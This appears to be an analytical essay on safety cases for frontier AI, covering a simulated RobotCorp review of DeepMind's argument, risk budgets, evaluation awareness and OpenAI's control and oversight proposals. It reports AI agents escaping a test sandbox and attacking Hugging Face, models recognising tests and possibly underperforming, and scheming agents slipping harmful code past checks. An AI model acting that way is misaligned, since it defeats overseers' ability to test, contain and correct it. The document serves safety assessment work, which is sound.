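In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's case again in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, this time from a customer's point of view. For twelve weeks they played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write its product software, and its safety team hopes to use DeepMind's case as the supplier's part of its own safety case.

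They searched DeepMind's argument for felicitous falsehoods, the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough to help people understand something. The rare event approximation in the shuttle's tree would qualify, because its error is negligible. To find such simplifications, they rewrote the argument so that every substitution of one thing for another became a separate step. They then classed each of the four candidates as a felicitous falsehood, a useful assumption or a defeater, and found that none was true enough to be a felicitous falsehood.

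| Assumption | Reason for doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A model's stealth is like a human's | A model may use strategies that no person would, and has more chances to act | No validation; recorded as a defeater |
| Oversight works as well on AI as on people | AI works faster and produces far more output | Withdrawn, and replaced by specific checks on code |
| Situational awareness has three parts: knowing about AI systems and their oversight, using that knowledge, and seeking more | A model might succeed by trying many options without understanding its situation | No evidence that the list is complete; recorded as a defeater |
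| A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm | Some kinds of harm need neither | Rejected; recorded as a defeater |

These verdicts do not independently confirm the April review, because Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both. RobotCorp also sets a much stricter limit than DeepMind did. It counts a single death or a loss of more than $10 million as unacceptable, which makes the last assumption in the table easier to refute. The doubts about human stealth and human oversight matter just as much for a billion-dollar loss.

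The exercise also showed that DeepMind's inability argument works only if people oversee the model about as well as they do inside Google. Barrett and colleagues therefore call it a control argument in disguise. A company that buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it, so RobotCorp could not reuse the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply the conditions under which a model is safe to use, as makers of industrial safety components do.

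### Numbers for an invented company

RobotCorp's safety case has something that DeepMind's lacks, a numerical limit that the authors divide among the causes of harm.

| Harm in the next three months | Limit |
|---|---|
| Through human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Through mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Through scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the total from anything. It is about 1 in 2,500 a year, so if 1,000 companies accepted the same risk, one of them would suffer unacceptable harm about every two and a half years on average.

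The division also goes wrong one level down. An agent could do harm through the product code it writes or by interfering directly with RobotCorp's computers. The paper notes that the scheming limit has not yet been divided between these two routes, but it gives the product code the full 1 in 40,000. That leaves nothing for the company's computers, where the paper promises only an "acceptable residual risk". A reviewer would have had little chance of noticing this if the limits had been stated only in words.

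Reviewers and automated tools check product code before release, and physical limits on the robot protect people from faults that get through. The safety case gives no value for the required detection rate, which it writes only as E. If the agent schemes and makes one attempt in three months, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 harmful change in 100, the checks may miss no more than 1 in 400. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require a test with about 1,200 planted faults and no misses. If the agent made ten attempts, the checks could miss only 1 in 4,000, and the test would need about 12,000 planted faults.

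The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the detection rate, but the case does not state that number. The calculation also assumes that the two barriers fail independently, but an agent that had read the robot's specifications might write code that was both hard to detect and within the physical limits.

By the end of the exercise, the authors had narrowed RobotCorp's decision to whether to fund the new controls, because nobody had yet gathered evidence that those controls worked. They also recommended dropping what remained of DeepMind's inability argument. They expect inability arguments to stop working altogether for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in a July 2026 incident.

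### When a model recognises a test

As with the shuttle's camera detector, 3,000 tests without a dangerous action support a rate below 1 in 1,000. This inference assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it behaves well in some tests only because it recognises them as tests, the developer can count only the others as evidence.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Rate the developer can rule out |
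|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 90 per cent | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99 per cent | 30 | 1 in 10 |

The shares in the table are invented, but models do recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which DeepMind judged to lack the abilities needed for scheming, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, and neither proves that a model would change its behaviour. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that the share is zero, and newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

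OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has three tiers for loss of control, and the lowest already includes models that can tell, if prompted, that they are in a test, and that may subtly underperform when instructed. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a sensible precaution, but an inability argument needs an upper bound.

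The table may be too optimistic, because models may be most likely to recognise the highest-stakes tests. For example, it is hard to stage a convincing opportunity for a model to copy itself to an outside server. Developers can measure recognition by asking the model or reading its written reasoning. But a low count is only weak evidence that the model rarely recognises tests, because it can recognise one without writing that down.

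### What established practice would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Its main objection is to timing, because AI developers tend to build a model, test it, and only then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing dangerous. Better tests would not resolve this objection. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but they base their safety argument on engineering decisions made throughout development.

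For a language model, such decisions might include changing the training to limit what the model learns about weapons, or deciding, before building it, whether to use an architecture whose reasoning people cannot follow. A safety case that starts after training can describe these choices but not influence them. The case should also continue after release, until the developer retires the model.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in how the arguments fit together. One published template goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. It doesn't explain why a system that fails the test tasks would also fail at all attacks, and this omission conceals the assumption that matters most.

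One example safety case starts from two hazardous events: a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, or a model can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It pairs the safety argument with a risk assessment, in which the developer identifies hazards, decides how much risk is acceptable, and controls and monitors each hazard. Reviewers can then check whether any known hazard lacks a test or safeguard, which is difficult when the case starts from whatever tests the developer happened to run.

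Their criticism of "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues had suggested reviewing a risk case, which resembles a counter-case, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point is a reason not to use one as an extra check. Barrett's team wrote three counter-cases in April and found them a good way to expose assumptions, including DeepMind's reliance on human oversight.

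Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, doubt that established methods can be applied to AI systems unchanged. Fault tree analysis suits systems that engineers build to a specification and whose failures they understand. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it, often have no correct answer to compare its output with, and cannot always explain its behaviour. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when the supplier changes it.

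A list of hazards can achieve only so much, since nobody can list an ability that has yet to appear. The case for recording decisions during training still holds, because those records may be the best evidence available if the developer cannot work out afterwards why a model behaves as it does.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI gained a reason to move in this direction in July, when its agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Any safety argument that relied on isolation alone had in effect set the probability of escape to zero, just as the shuttle's fault tree does for lost stop commands.

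OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The post contains guidelines but no finished safety case, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

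According to the Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and should attack their own test environments to find weaknesses. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold works like a break-even value. For example, if the claim is that a model acts dangerously less than once in 100 situations, and the evidence is 3,000 tests with no dangerous action, recognition must stay below 90 per cent.

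The guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to internal use and public release, with four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI accepted that sandboxing alone cannot contain a highly capable model, and has cut its training environments off from the live internet and added further barriers. The report also describes an escape on 20 September, when a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network settings. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

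The layers do not protect equally at every stage. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they may connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its code, so the sandbox protects much less. If four layers each failed independently with a probability of 0.1, losing one would raise the probability that they all fail from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A safety case written for training would therefore give the wrong figure for internal use, even though the model was the same. The layers may also fail together, as several alignment techniques can fail under the same conditions.

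OpenAI gives one figure that a reviewer could use. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million. Most of the damage at Knight came from the time people took to stop the orders, and OpenAI's figure excludes any time before the instruction is given. A safety case would also need the detection time.

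The power to stop a model stays largely inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the company revised it in 2025, its leadership makes the decision and the board can reverse it. In November OpenAI also named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with procedures for disputes and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports what each will do:

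- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

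The assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, which is far more than Barrett's team could see. This access should let them check assumptions that no outsider could judge from a published summary. ITPro describes their job as examining and reporting, so OpenAI could still proceed despite their objections, although a critical public report would make that harder.

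At the end of November, OpenAI called on all leading developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would first have to prove that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. What would count as well enough remains open. Under the proposal, developers would make the safety argument before the capability exists, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues want.

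### When a justification lapses

DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. The April reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this period to anything measurable, and that developers spend such periods adding the abilities DeepMind argued the model lacks. Situational awareness and the planning that stealth requires both make an assistant more useful. RobotCorp's case deals with this better because it covers only one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code until somebody repeats the checks.

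The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires a developer that signs it to explain, in a report to the EU's AI Office, why the risks of a model are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer has to update the report. OpenAI's governance framework contains a commitment in almost the same words, but does not list the conditions for any particular model.

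The requirement is close to the "sign that it is false" field in an assumption register, but developers can meet it without giving a number. A developer could write "if the model becomes significantly more capable", and people could then disagree about whether this had happened. "If the model recognises more than half of our tests" would be much easier to check. Most of this information goes to regulators, not the public. OpenAI describes its published framework as a summary of the fuller document that the Code requires. OpenAI's risk tiers use words, not probabilities, to describe what a model can do.

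California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to undergo an outside audit. In 2026 OpenAI announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for auditors. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether one of the lapse conditions had already occurred, which a reader could not learn from the published framework.

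Without such access, disputes start from what the company has chosen to publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian act when it released a new coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation. In November the state sued the company. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If that count is right, the assumption that OpenAI could contain its models had failed many times before the public heard of it.
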